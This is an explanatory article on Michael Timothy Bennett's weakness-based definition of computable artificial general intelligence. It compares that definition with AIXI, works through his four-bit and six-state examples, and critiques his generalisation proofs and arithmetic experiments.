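# Michael Timothy Bennett's formal definition of computable AGI

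## What problem was Bennett's definition meant to solve?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn to cope with almost any kind of problem. In *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), Michael Timothy Bennett, then at the Australian National University, proposed defining it mathematically as an agent that always picks the "weakest" model consistent with its examples, meaning the one that rules out least. He offered this as an alternative to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 and that Bennett calls perhaps the only formal account of AGI with a proof of optimality. Bennett objects that no computer can run AIXI and that its optimality depends on an arbitrary choice.

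### Legg–Hutter intelligence and AIXI

AIXI comes with a matching measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through psychologists' definitions and condensed them into one phrase, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make that exact, they have an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for getting from everything that has happened so far to its next action, and its intelligence is

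$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $V_\mu^\pi$ is the policy's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. The set $E$ contains every environment that a program could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a description of it on a chosen universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program). For example, a short loop can print a trillion zeros, so that string has low complexity. A long random string almost always has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string can print it.

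Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, so simple environments dominate the sum. The chess computer Deep Blue would do very well in one fairly complex environment and badly in nearly all others, so its score is very low. AIXI is the agent with the highest score. It weights each computable environment that could have produced its history by $2^{-K}$, looks ahead through the possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

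AIXI can learn from few examples because it prefers short programs. Suppose the history so far is 2, 4, 6, 8. One program prints $2k$ as the $k$-th number and predicts 10. Another prints $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$, which gives the same four numbers and then 58. (The long formula is $2k$ plus a term that is zero in the first four places.) Legg and Hutter use this pair to show why intelligence tests reward simplicity. Both rules fit the data, and some rule fits with any fifth number, so something besides the data has to decide between them. If the second program is 20 bits longer than the first, AIXI gives it about a millionth of the weight, so it predicts 10 after only four numbers.

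A theorem supports this for pure prediction. When a program generates a sequence without randomness, a predictor that weighs programs in this way makes a number of mistakes bounded by a multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, so it learns simple sequences after few mistakes.

### The two faults

Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Proving that a program is the shortest that produces a given output requires ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell whether one that is still running will ever stop. AIXI relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so it is uncomputable too. Legg and Hutter add that even if $K$ were known, looking ahead over all possible futures would be infeasible in practice.

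Legg and Hutter did not think this invalidated their definition. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although nobody can check a sequence for every regularity. Legg and Hutter argue that a definition should likewise be as strong and clean as possible, while practical tests approximate it. Bennett grants that good approximations of AIXI exist, but he objects to its foundation. AIXI uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is measurable in principle, as a proxy for how well a model will predict the future. He writes that researchers had hardly questioned this choice of proxy and that a computable AGI would need a different one.

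The other fault concerns the choice of universal machine, which affects program length much as the choice of language affects the length of a text. This hardly matters for Kolmogorov complexity, because any universal machine can imitate any other using a fixed translation program, so changing machines adds at most a constant. The same is true of the mistake bound for prediction. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee, because it acts as well as predicts.

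Leike and Hutter's main construction is the "dogmatic prior". (A prior is the set of weights that an agent gives to the possible environments before it has seen anything.) For any computable policy, however foolish, they define an environment that behaves just like AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. They prove that some universal machine gives this environment nearly all of the starting weight. That weight doesn't change while the agent follows the policy, because the environment and the ordinary mixture then look identical. A small number $\varepsilon$ sets how strong the dogma is. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent stays about 99% sure that deviating leads to zero reward forever. Deviating can then be worth at most about 0.0099 on a scale from 0 to 1, so AIXI sticks to the policy whenever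 it expects more than 0.01 from following it.

In their bit-prediction example, a policy that gets every third bit right earns an average reward of one third, which is well above the threshold. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior therefore follows that policy and does worse than random guessing.

Scores on the intelligence measure depend heavily on the choice of machine. If the measure uses a different machine from AIXI's prior, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. Changing only the measure's machine can give AIXI a score of almost 0 and some other policy a score of almost 1. Every computable policy, including one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine.

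Bennett's paper also cites AIXI's Pareto optimality, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This property does little to distinguish AIXI from other agents, because Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal across the computable environments. For any policy, there is an environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes its rival. They conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory, dependent on the choice of the UTM" (the universal Turing machine).

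Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory account of what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller tried to give one in 2010 and failed. Requiring that the chosen machine need only a short translation program to and from some standard machine just moves the arbitrary choice to the standard machine. The dogmatic machine might meet this requirement anyway, because with $\varepsilon$ at one thousandth, it needs only about ten extra bits to run the standard machine's programs.

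Restricting an agent to what a computer can run does not remove its dependence on the choice of prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a prior that stops AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI, from taking any action at all. So Bennett had two separate problems to solve, incomputability and dependence on the prior, and solving the first would not automatically solve the second.

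### Bennett's diagnosis: a mind behind an interpreter

Leike and Hutter trace the failure to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts future reward has to start collecting reward early, while it still knows little, so it relies on its prior and never gathers the evidence that would correct it. They suggest adding an exploration component. One agent that has one, BayesExp, approaches the best achievable reward on average whichever machine is chosen, but it has to try things it knows are very probably harmful or dangerous.

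Bennett reads the same result as a symptom of an older problem. He describes the situation with three functions: $f_1$ is the agent's mind, a program; $f_2$ is the interpreter that runs it; and $f_3$ is the reality, including the agent's body, in which the agent succeeds or fails. Success depends on the whole composition, $f_3(f_2(f_1))$. Suppose the program outputs a 1, which one interpreter turns into a step to the left and another into a step to the right. If the food is on the left, the agent reaches it only with the first interpreter, even though the program is the same. On this view, a claim that $f_1$ is optimal means nothing until somebody specifies $f_2$, which is why Bennett calls such a claim subjective.

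He compares the arrangement to Cartesian dualism, the doctrine that mind and body are separate things. Descartes held that they meet in the pineal gland. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) Bennett gave the fault its own name, "computational dualism", and extended the charge from AIXI to the whole idea of intelligent software: software is nothing more than a configuration of hardware, so it has no behaviour of its own to be intelligent with. He has not softened since. AI researchers "have exchanged the pineal gland for a Turing machine", writes Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*

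Bennett's sketch is looser than the theorem it is meant to explain. In Leike and Hutter's proofs, the universal machine sets how much weight AIXI initially gives to each possible environment. It does not sit between AIXI's decisions and their effects, so swapping it changes what the agent believes but not what its actions do. Bennett does say that he is simplifying, "with some abuse of notation". But the difference affects the choice of remedy, since someone who blames the agent's starting beliefs will look for better beliefs or more exploration, while someone who blames the interpreter will try to remove it.

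Bennett tried to remove the separation between an agent's thinking and the reality that determines whether the agent succeeds. He drew on enactive cognition, a view from cognitive science that thinking is the activity of a body in its surroundings, not a separate process that sends them commands. On this view, someone who works out a sum with pen and paper does part of the thinking on the paper. The idea appealed to Bennett because it places cognition within that same reality.

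To put this into his notation, he borrows pancomputationalism, the idea that everything is a computing system. The universe becomes a single machine, and mind, body and surroundings are all software running on it. The composition changes from $f_3(f_2(f_1))$ to $f_2(f_3(f_1))$, with the mind as a part of reality. Because $f_2$ is now the same for every agent, Bennett argues, one can compare agents by $f_3(f_1)$ alone.

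Bennett acknowledges that this means giving up the familiar picture of an agent with a model of its environment. He replaces that model with a model of a task, which only has to describe how to reach a certain goal and can leave out everything irrelevant to it. This change is also supposed to provide computability. Physical machinery is finite, so an agent's body can carry out only finitely many true-or-false tests on the world. That leaves finitely many candidate models, and a program can in principle go through them all and count how much each one permits. This count, which Bennett calls weakness, replaces compression as the proxy.

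### Why generalisation

To define intelligence, Bennett starts from Legg and Hutter's phrase and adapts it to his setting, so that achieving goals in a wide range of environments becomes completing a wide range of tasks. He then sides with the AI researcher François Chollet, who argued in 2019 that intelligence is better understood as the ability to generalise, measured by how little information an agent needs to become skilled at something.

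In his main argument, Bennett considers an agent whose designer knew in advance which environments it would face and stored a winning sequence of actions for each in a lookup table. With a long enough table, the agent achieves its goals in a wide range of environments, but it has learned nothing and fails in any environment missing from the table. (Bennett likens the table to the Chinese Room, John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book.) AIXI has no such foreknowledge, so any success it has must come from inferring a good model from limited experience. Bennett concludes that AIXI's success depends on its ability to generalise.

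Leike and Hutter show that a policy can score well on Legg and Hutter's measure by using a finite table, even though the measure covers infinitely many environments. This holds at least in their version of the measure, which gives later rewards less weight. The table records what AIXI would do for a limited number of steps, and a policy that follows it can score nearly as well as AIXI. If each step's reward counts for 95% as much as the one before, a table covering the first hundred steps comes within about 0.006 of AIXI's score, where the maximum possible score is 1. The policy would do this without learning anything, although the table would be enormous and somebody would have to know AIXI's moves to fill it in.

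Legg and Hutter saw the issue themselves. They remark that trying a vast number of solutions until one works needs little intelligence, and that intelligence seems to be the ability to adapt and learn as quickly as possible. This is close to Chollet's position as Bennett reports it.

Bennett's preference also draws on his earlier work, which used generalisation to explain how people grasp intentions and the meanings of words. He finds a notion of intelligence that covers such things more compelling than one that covers only the pursuit of reward. But he does not accept Chollet's formal measure, which also rests on Kolmogorov complexity. He considers it as subjective as AIXI's performance, a criticism he repeated in his 2025 survey.

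### From the 2021 paper to the seventh version

The notion of a task predates the 2022 paper. It comes from Bennett's *Symbol Emergence and The Solutions to Any Task*, which he posted in September 2021 and presented at that year's conference on Artificial General Intelligence. There he contrasts two ways to specify a game such as chess, by listing every legal game or by stating the rules that all legal games share. He calls the first an extensional solution and the second an intensional solution, and argues that an agent that always constructs intensional solutions would qualify as an AGI. He calls an agent that always constructs extensional solutions a "mimic", which is equivalent to a lookup table.

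In the 2021 paper, Bennett already describes good rules as weak ones, meaning they are true in as many states of the machinery as the task allows. He leaves a worked-out measure of weakness to "a much longer and more technical paper". He also addresses computability, writing that a sufficiently limited language makes the search for an intensional solution finite, but that this only transfers the difficulty from designing the AGI to designing the language.

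Bennett posted seven versions of *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, the more technical paper, on the preprint server arXiv between 21 May and 22 November 2022. He reworded the definition of AGI between the fourth and seventh versions. Under the older wording, which draws on Chollet, an agent that prefers the weakest rulesets (Bennett's word for models of a task) is an AGI because it generalises from the least information. Under the newer wording, an AGI is "an agent proven to maximise intelligence", where intelligence means completing a wide range of tasks, which the ability to generalise makes possible. Both wordings describe the same agent, which chooses the weakest model.

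## How does the paper define a task, weakness and AGI?

Bennett builds his definition of AGI in steps, starting from the possible states of the world. In an appendix to the seventh version, he illustrates these steps with a world of four bits.

### Tests, statements and extensions

The world has a set of states, $\Omega$. The four-bit world has 16 of them, from 0000 to 1111. A *declarative program* is a true-or-false test on the state, written as a function $f : \Omega \to \{\text{true}, \text{false}\}$. For each state $\omega$, the set $h_\omega$ contains every test that is true in that state, and $H$ is the collection of all these sets. A test can be true without anybody perceiving or interpreting it, so Bennett doesn't need to include an interpreter.

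The finitely many tests that an agent's machinery (its sensors, its memory and the parts that act on the world) can carry out form its vocabulary $V$. The four-bit example has twelve:

| Test | True when |
|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | bit 1, 2, 3 or 4 (in that order) is 1 |
| e, f, g, h | bit 1, 2, 3 or 4 (in that order) is 0 |
| i | j and k are both true |
| j | bit 1 equals bit 3 |
| k | bit 2 equals bit 4 |
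| l | i is true, or bit 2 is 1 |

A statement is a set of tests from the vocabulary that can all be true at once. So {a, b} is a statement, while {a, e} is not, because bit 1 can't be both 1 and 0. The set of all statements is

$$L = \{x \subseteq V : x \subseteq h \text{ for some } h \in H\}$$

The extension of a statement $x$ consists of all the statements that contain it, which are the ways of completing it:

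$$Z_x = \{y \in L : x \subseteq y\}$$

The extension $Z_X$ of a set of statements $X$ is the union of its members' extensions. A statement is complete when, for some state, it contains every test that is true in that state. Its four bits identify it, so 1111 can stand for {a, b, c, d, i, j, k, l}. The extension of {a, b} contains four complete statements: 1100, 1101, 1110 and 1111.

### Tasks and models

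A task is a triple $\langle S, D, M \rangle$. $S$ is a set of statements called situations. A decision is a completion of a situation, and $D \subseteq Z_S$ is the set of correct decisions. In ordinary machine learning terms, a situation is an input, and a decision is that input with an output attached.

In the example's main task, the agent sees bits 1 and 2 and has to copy them into bits 3 and 4. The four situations are {a, b}, {e, b}, {a, f} and {e, f}, and the correct decisions are 1111, 0101, 1010 and 0000 respectively.

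$M$ is the set of models. A model is a statement that serves as a rule: it permits a decision if the decision contains it. To be a model of the task, a statement $m$ has to satisfy

$$Z_S \cap Z_m = D$$

In the task's situations, a model permits every correct decision and no incorrect one. It can permit anything in other situations. Both {i} and {j, k} are models of the copying task. An agent with a model $m$ receives a situation $s$, picks a decision that belongs to both $Z_s$ and $Z_m$, and completes the task if that decision is in $D$.

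Bennett's agent makes a single decision, whereas AIXI takes turns with its environment. He argues that a general definition shouldn't presuppose sequences of actions, because they don't matter for some problems, such as classification. When a problem does need a sequence, the agent can choose a whole plan as one decision. Bennett (2023) illustrates this with chess in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*. The situation is a position on the board, a decision is a sequence of moves by both players from there, and the decision is correct if the agent wins.

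In the chess example, the opponent chooses half of the moves, so the agent can't just pick a winning sequence and play it. The agent could make a new decision every turn, since Bennett allows a decision to come partway through what an earlier one started, and a state can include the whole history so far. But the definitions don't connect a decision to the situations it leads to. AIXI makes that connection by looking ahead.

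He also replaces reward with a yes-or-no verdict. The agent's body supplies urges such as hunger, which rank the possible decisions, and every decision above some threshold is "good enough" and therefore correct. This means he doesn't have to express all goals as numbers, but two decisions above the threshold count the same even if one is far better. The definition takes the verdicts as given, and Bennett concedes that working out which decisions deserve credit for a success is itself a hard problem.

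### Generalisation, weakness and AGI

A learner rarely sees a whole task. One task is a child of another, its parent, if its situations are some but not all of the parent's and its correct decisions are all correct in the parent too:

$$S_{\text{child}} \subset S_{\text{parent}}, \qquad D_{\text{child}} \subseteq D_{\text{parent}}$$

The learner knows the child task completely and chooses one of its models. The model generalises if it also belongs to $M_{\text{parent}}$. An agent's ability to generalise is the probability that its way of choosing models yields one that generalises, when all tasks are equally likely.

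Weakness is the number of statements in a model's extension:

$$w(m) = |Z_m|$$

A weak model rules out little. For example, "the restaurant is closed on Mondays" is weaker than "the restaurant is open only on Tuesdays from six to nine" because it is compatible with many more timetables.

An AGI, in the seventh version, is an agent that maximises intelligence, which Bennett equates with the ability to generalise. Proposition 3 then identifies such an agent. It is one that always selects a model

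$$m^* \in \underset{m \in M}{\arg\max}\; w(m)$$

In the seventh version, the weakest-model rule is a theorem about AGI that depends on a separate proof that weaker models are more likely to generalise. In the fourth version, the rule was part of the definition itself (Definition 0). Anyone who rejects the proof can keep the seventh version's definition and look for a different agent that satisfies it, but the fourth version's definition is harder to keep without the rule.

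### The four-bit example and a tie

Bennett illustrates the rule with a child of the copying task that contains only the two situations where bit 2 is 1. Its correct decisions are 1111 and 0101. He compares two of its models.

The model {i, j, k, l} means "copy both bits". It permits 1111, 0101, 1010 and 0000, so its weakness is 4. The model {b, d, j} means "bits 2 and 4 are both 1, and bit 3 copies bit 1". It permits only the two decisions already seen, so its weakness is 2. Both models are correct in every situation of the child task. As the theory predicts, the weaker model, {i, j, k, l}, generalises to the parent task. It is correct in every situation there, while {b, d, j} permits no decision when bit 2 is 0.

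The paper does not discuss a third model, {d, j}, but it can be checked against the 16 states. This model is the rule "copy bit 1, and always set bit 4 to 1". It fits the child task because bit 4 is 1 in both examples.

| Model | Decisions it permits | Weakness | Works on the parent task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {i, j, k, l} | 1111, 0101, 1010, 0000 | 4 | Yes |
| {b, d, j} | 1111, 0101 | 2 | No |
| {d, j} | 1111, 0101, 1011, 0001 | 4 | No |

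When bits 1 and 2 are 1 and 0, {d, j} gives 1011 instead of the correct 1010. But {d, j} is exactly as weak as the copying rule, so we can't use weakness to choose between them.

A full count by hand gives 44 models of the child task, 33 with weakness 2 and 11 with weakness 4. Ten of those 11 are different ways of writing the copying rule, such as {i} and {j, k}, and the other is {d, j}. An agent that picked one of the 11 at random would usually be right, but only because this vocabulary has ten ways to write one rule and one way to write the other. Choosing the shortest model would also have worked, since {i} is the only model with one test, but that too depends on the vocabulary having a single test for the whole copying rule.

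The tie contradicts Bennett's claim that this child task is "sufficient", which by his definition means that every weakest model of the child is also a weakest model of the parent. A learner given a sufficient child task could be "absolutely certain of the rules of the parent task", but it can't be certain here because {d, j} is among the weakest models. Adding one more example, the situation where bit 1 is 1 and bit 2 is 0, would make the child task sufficient, because it rules out {d, j} and leaves only the ten wordings of the copying rule. The tie does not refute Proposition 3, which concerns the chance of generalising across all possible parent tasks. One of those parents, "Copy bit 1 and set bit 4 to 1", has the same two examples, and {d, j} is the right model for it.

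### Two mismatches between the definitions and the example

These counts, like the lists in Bennett's appendix, cover only complete statements, and the example works only if they do. His definition of $L$ also includes partial statements, as it must, because situations such as {a, b} are partial. If extensions included partial statements too, {i, j, k, l} would have weakness 49 and {b, d, j} would have weakness 56, so the model that merely repeats the examples would be the weaker one. The copying rule written as {i} would have weakness 392, although it is true in exactly the same states as {i, j, k, l}, so weakness would partly depend on how briefly the rule was written. The child task would also have no models, because no statement would satisfy $Z_S \cap Z_m = D$ for the correct decisions he lists.

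The 2022 paper also places an extra condition on models. Everything a model permits must consist of tests that appear in at least one correct decision:

$$z \subseteq \bigcup_{d \in D} d \quad \text{for all } z \in Z_m$$

The preferred model in the example violates this condition. Bits 2 and 4 are 1 in both of the child task's correct decisions, so the tests f (bit 2 is 0) and h (bit 4 is 0) never appear in them. But {i, j, k, l} permits 1010 and 0000, which both contain f and h. Enforcing the condition would disqualify all 11 of the weakest models and leave the 33 that permit only the two examples, none of which generalises. Bennett drops the condition in the 2023 paper and defines models by $Z_S \cap Z_m = D$ alone, which is also the sensible way to read the 2022 definition.

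### Why the definition is computable, and what the search costs

A vocabulary of $|V|$ tests has $2^{|V|}$ subsets, so there are at most that many statements. In finite time, a program can go through them one by one, keep those that satisfy the equation for a model, count the members of each one's extension and return a model with the largest extension.

The program needs information about which combinations of tests are possible. Bennett says that nobody can construct $H$, the full set of truths about every state. In his worked example of fitting a curve to data, he instead gets $L$ from how a computer stores the numbers. He converts each possible pair of input and output values into a set of tests, and the statements are the subsets of those sets. This works when a designer can list the possible inputs and outputs in advance. For a robot in an unfamiliar building, somebody would have to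 supply that information in another way.

The definition is also far from practical, even though it is computable. The twelve tests of the four-bit world have 4,096 subsets, of which 878 are possible statements. With 100 tests there are about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ subsets, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. A better search might skip most of them, but Bennett offers no general shortcut and concludes that the vocabulary must be small.

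He therefore recommends limiting the vocabulary to the tests that a particular kind of task requires. His model for this is the Apperception Engine, a DeepMind program that finds rules behind sequences of observations. Its designers gave it a language for describing spatial relations over time. This makes the search manageable, but the program cannot express anything outside that language.

### The utility of intelligence and superintelligence

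An agent that always picks the weakest model may still gain nothing by it. Bennett measures how much there is to gain with what he calls the utility of intelligence:

$$\varepsilon = \max_{m \in M} \big(w(m) - |D|\big)$$

The 2022 paper has "arg max", which would return a model instead of a number. Bennett (2023), the follow-up on computational dualism, uses "max". The formula counts the decisions that the weakest model permits beyond those already known to be correct. In the four-bit child task, $\varepsilon = 4 - 2 = 2$. In the parent task it is $4 - 4 = 0$, because the agent already has the correct decision for every situation and could look it up.

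Bennett says that $\varepsilon$ also falls towards zero when the vocabulary is too poor to express the pattern behind the correct decisions. In the four-bit example, however, removing the tests i, j, k and l leaves the child task with no models at all, so the formula has nothing to maximise. Irrelevant tests, by contrast, inflate $\varepsilon$. Suppose the world had a fifth bit that played no part in the task, and the agent could test whether it was 0 or 1. Every decision would then come in two versions, the child task's figures would become $8 - 4$, and $\varepsilon$ would double to 4 although the agent had nothing more to learn. Bennett advises designers to make $\varepsilon$ large while keeping the vocabulary as small as possible, which would discourage adding such tests.

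The small vocabulary drops out of his definition of artificial superintelligence, however. In the appendix, a superintelligence is an AGI whose vocabulary maximises the utility of intelligence:

$$V^* \in \underset{V \subset \Lambda}{\arg\max}\; \varepsilon, \qquad \Lambda = \bigcup_{h \in H} h$$

Here $\Lambda$ contains every test that is true in at least one state of the world. An AGI and a superintelligence choose models by the same rule and differ only in what their machinery can sense, store and do. Bennett later treats the best rule combined with the best vocabulary as an upper bound on intelligent behaviour.

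This definition is less complete than the one for AGI. Bennett intends the vocabulary to suit a whole set of tasks, but the formula gives $\varepsilon$ for one task and does not specify how to combine the values for several. The argument for computability also does not apply here, because an AGI searches the statements of one finite vocabulary, whereas the search for a superintelligence's vocabulary covers all the tests that the world permits, and there may be infinitely many.

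## Does choosing the weakest model generalise best?

Bennett supports the weakest-model rule with a proof and an experiment. The proof fails under his own definition of a model, because if all tasks are equally likely, every valid model of a child task has the same chance of generalising. His formula holds only under a looser definition, in which a model can permit wrong decisions. In the experiment, which used small arithmetic problems, the weakest model generalised more often than the shortest in all six settings, and the difference was clear in five.

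### The sufficiency proof

In his 2023 paper on weak and short hypotheses, Bennett divides all statements into two groups to find the chance that a model $m$ of a child task generalises to an unknown parent. $Z_S$ contains every possible decision in the child's situations, right or wrong, and $\overline{Z_S}$ contains all other statements, which we can call unseen.

All valid models agree on $Z_S$, where they permit the correct decisions $D$ and nothing else. They can differ only in which unseen statements they permit, so

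$$|Z_m| = |D| + |\overline{Z_S} \cap Z_m|$$

and a weaker model always permits more unseen statements. The 2023 paper gives a muddled reason for this step, but Bennett (2025), in *How to Build Conscious Machines*, his doctoral thesis, explains it properly.

Next he counts parents. A parent adds situations to the child's, and the correct decisions in them could be any set of unseen statements. A group of $n$ statements has $2^n$ subsets, so Bennett takes $2^{|\overline{Z_S}|}$ as the number of possible parents. He takes the number of subsets that lie wholly within what $m$ permits as the number of parents to which $m$ generalises. With all tasks equally likely, the probability that $m$ generalises is

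$$p = \frac{2^{|\overline{Z_S} \cap Z_m|}}{2^{|\overline{Z_S}|}}$$

Each additional unseen statement that a model permits doubles its probability of generalising. With ten unseen statements, a model that permits eight of them has a probability of 1/4, and one that permits five has a probability of 1/32. If the formula is right, the weakest model is always the best choice.

### The necessity proof

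Bennett also argues that a learner has to choose the weakest model. A model of the parent must permit all of the parent's correct decisions, so its weakness must be at least the number of those decisions. A weaker model is more likely to reach that number.

The argument establishes only a minimum weakness. If the parent task has four correct decisions, a model of weakness 2 is certain to fail, but a model of weakness 40 has no proven advantage over one of weakness 4. Reaching the minimum doesn't guarantee success either. In the four-bit example, {d, j} was as weak as the copying rule but still failed on the parent task. The 2022 paper concludes more cautiously that "a sufficiently weak model is necessary for generalisation".

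This gap would not matter if the sufficiency formula were correct. The formula's value rises with every unseen statement that a model permits, so the formula alone would imply that only a weakest model is optimal. Both claims therefore depend on the formula.

### Weak and short models in a six-state world

Bennett needs to show that weakness is more than brevity under another name. His informal example is "all things are blue crabs", which is short but rules out almost everything. His formal example has six complete statements. Their letters fit the four-bit world described earlier, with only six of its 16 states possible:

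| State | j: bit 1 equals bit 3 | k: bit 2 equals bit 4 | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1111 | true | true | true |
| 0101 | true | true | true |
| 0111 | false | true | false |
| 1011 | true | false | false |
| 1010 | true | true | false |
| 0000 | true | true | false |

The child task has the two situations where bit 2 is 1, and its correct decisions are 1111 and 0101. The only possible wrong decision is 0111. Bennett lists two models, {j, k} and {z}. He measures weakness by counting complete statements, which gives {j, k} a weakness of 4 and {z} a weakness of 2. He says a learner who prefers weak models picks {j, k}, while one who prefers short models picks {z}.

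He overlooks {j}, which is a valid model because it permits both correct decisions and excludes 0111. It permits five of the six states, so it is weaker than {j, k}, and it has only one test, so it is as short as {z}. The weakest model is therefore also one of the shortest. A learner who prefers short models could still break the tie badly and pick {z}, but the example doesn't show that choosing the weakest model ever requires choosing a longer one.

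The example works if 1011, printed as {a, f, c, d, j}, is replaced with 1110, which is {a, b, c, h, j}. The new state is a wrong decision in one of the child's situations, and {j} permits it, so {j} is no longer a model. Now {j, k} is the only weakest model, with weakness 4, and {z} is the only shortest, with weakness 2. The corrected example supports Bennett's point that the two preferences can conflict, but his thesis still prints the original.

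### What the formula counts

The repaired example is small enough to check the formula by hand. Bennett's papers do not include this check. The unseen states are 1010 and 0000. {j, k} permits both, so its probability under the formula is $2^2/2^2 = 1$. {z} permits neither, so its probability is $2^0/2^2 = 1/4$.

If the parent adds the two situations where bit 2 is 0, its extra correct decisions could include neither unseen state, only 1010, only 0000, or both. That gives four possible parents. Bennett's definition requires a model to permit exactly the correct decisions. The model {j, k} does so only when both unseen states are correct, and {z} does so only when neither is. Each model is right for one parent in four, so they tie.

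The result depends entirely on what counts as generalising:

| A model generalises if it permits | {j, k} | {z} |
|---|---|---|
| every correct decision, and perhaps wrong ones | 4 of 4 parents | 1 of 4 |
| every correct decision and no wrong ones (Bennett's definition) | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| no wrong decisions, and perhaps not all the correct ones | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The formula's answers match the top row. Under the condition in the bottom row, the stronger model would win.

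The same tie occurs beyond this example. Once the parent's situations $S'$ are fixed, a model $m$ fits exactly one set of correct decisions, $Z_{S'} \cap Z_m$. Every valid model of the child therefore fits the same number of parents, one for each possible choice of $S'$. If all pairs $\langle S, D \rangle$ are equally likely, a weaker valid model is no more likely to generalise than a stronger one. Since the 2022 paper defines an AGI as an agent with the greatest possible ability to generalise, any agent that always picks a valid model would then qualify.

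The looser condition would make the formula correct, but it would also accept a model that gives an agent no guidance. Bennett extends the formula to a learner with no examples and finds that its best model is the empty statement, which contains no tests and so rules out nothing. He writes that "the optimal hypothesis given no information is to assume nothing". The formula gives this model a probability of 1 for every task. Under his actual definition, the empty statement is a model only of tasks in which no decision can be wrong.

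Bennett also concludes that no other proxy can do at least as well as weakness on every pair of child and parent tasks and better on at least one. This is true, but it is equally true of every other proxy. Because all proxies have the same average success, none can beat another on one pair without doing worse on a different pair. Leike and Hutter similarly objected to AIXI's Pareto optimality on the grounds that every policy is Pareto optimal.

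Weak models would do better under the sensible assumption that every situation has at least one correct decision. In three of the four parents above, at least one new situation has none. Excluding those three would leave only the parent with both unseen states, and {j, k} would beat {z}. But the assumption would only eliminate models that leave some situations without an answer. Models that answer every situation would still tie, however weak they were.

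### Bennett's revisions

Bennett has since acknowledged that he miscounted the tasks. In an appendix to *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica, 2024), he credits the AI researcher Nora Belrose with pointing out the mistake and calls it "a significant error which has now been corrected".

In the revised proof, each policy (Bennett's later word for a model) has a "policy task", which is the broadest task whose correct outputs are exactly what the policy permits. The proof also treats two tasks as equivalent if they have the same correct outputs, even when their situations differ. The formula is the same, but its numerator now counts "non-equivalent parents".

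This does not remove the problem, because the appendix still defines a correct policy as one that permits exactly the correct outputs. One step of the proof is the claim that a policy correct for a parent is also correct for its children. That is true under the looser condition but not under the appendix's definition. In the six-state world, {j, k} is correct for the parent in which both unseen states are correct. One child of that parent has three situations, including the one that leads to 1010, and only 1111 and 0101 are correct for it. Because {j, k} permits 1010, it is wrong for this child.

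Grouping equivalent tasks creates another difficulty, because a policy can be correct for some tasks in a group and wrong for others. The share of groups in which it succeeds at least once is therefore not its chance of success on a random task.

*Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) also keeps the strict definition and relies on the 2023 proofs without repeating them. The thesis repeats the revised proof with the extra explanation mentioned above. None of these works adopts the looser definition that would make the formula correct. They also keep the assumption that produces the tie, which is that all tasks are equally likely. Bennett defends this assumption in the thesis on the grounds that "Anything else is an unnecessary assumption".

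In *A Reply to "Is Complexity An Illusion?"* (2024), Gabriel Simmons raises a separate objection to the strict definition. He tries to express a simple rule: label a red box "red" and a blue box "blue". He uses four tests, two for the colours and two for the labels, and proves that none of the 16 possible policies is correct. A program that checks the non-empty policies one by one confirms this. No policy works because a policy has to be part of every correct output, and "red box, red label" and "blue box, blue label" have no test in common. Only the empty policy is part of both, and it also permits the wrong labels.

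Bennett replies in the thesis that a designer can add a test that distinguishes the classes. A test for "the label matches the colour" would do this, much as the test i expresses the whole copying rule in the four-bit world. The designer would also have to rewrite the correct outputs as complete statements that include the new test. Simmons's result therefore leaves open whether weak models generalise better, but it shows how much a designer has to build into the vocabulary before a suitable model exists.

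### The arithmetic experiments

The experiments avoid the problem with the formula because they measure generalisation directly. Bennett wrote a program that learns rules about eight-bit strings. Each string contains four bits of input followed by the four-bit result of a binary addition or multiplication. Four input bits have 16 possible values, so each operation has 16 correct strings. In each trial, the program chose one of the eight positions and deleted that bit from every string. The shortened strings were the situations, and a correct decision restored the missing bit.

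The program then took a random sample of the correct strings as the child task and found a weakest and a shortest model of it. A model generalised if, across all the situations, it permitted the 16 correct strings and no others, which is the strict definition again. Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials per setting. The table gives the share of trials in which each model generalised, with 95% confidence intervals:

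| Operation | Examples | Weakest model | Shortest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | .11 ± .039 | .10 ± .037 |
| Addition | 10 | .27 ± .064 | .13 ± .048 |
| Addition | 14 | .68 ± .106 | .24 ± .097 |
| Multiplication | 6 | .05 ± .026 | .01 ± .011 |
| Multiplication | 10 | .16 ± .045 | .08 ± .034 |
| Multiplication | 14 | .46 ± .061 | .21 ± .050 |

For addition with six examples, there is no detectable difference. In the other five settings the intervals do not overlap, although for multiplication with ten examples they almost touch. The most convincing result is for addition with 14 examples, where the weakest model generalised nearly three times as often. It still failed in about a third of those trials, even though only two of the 16 strings were missing from the sample.

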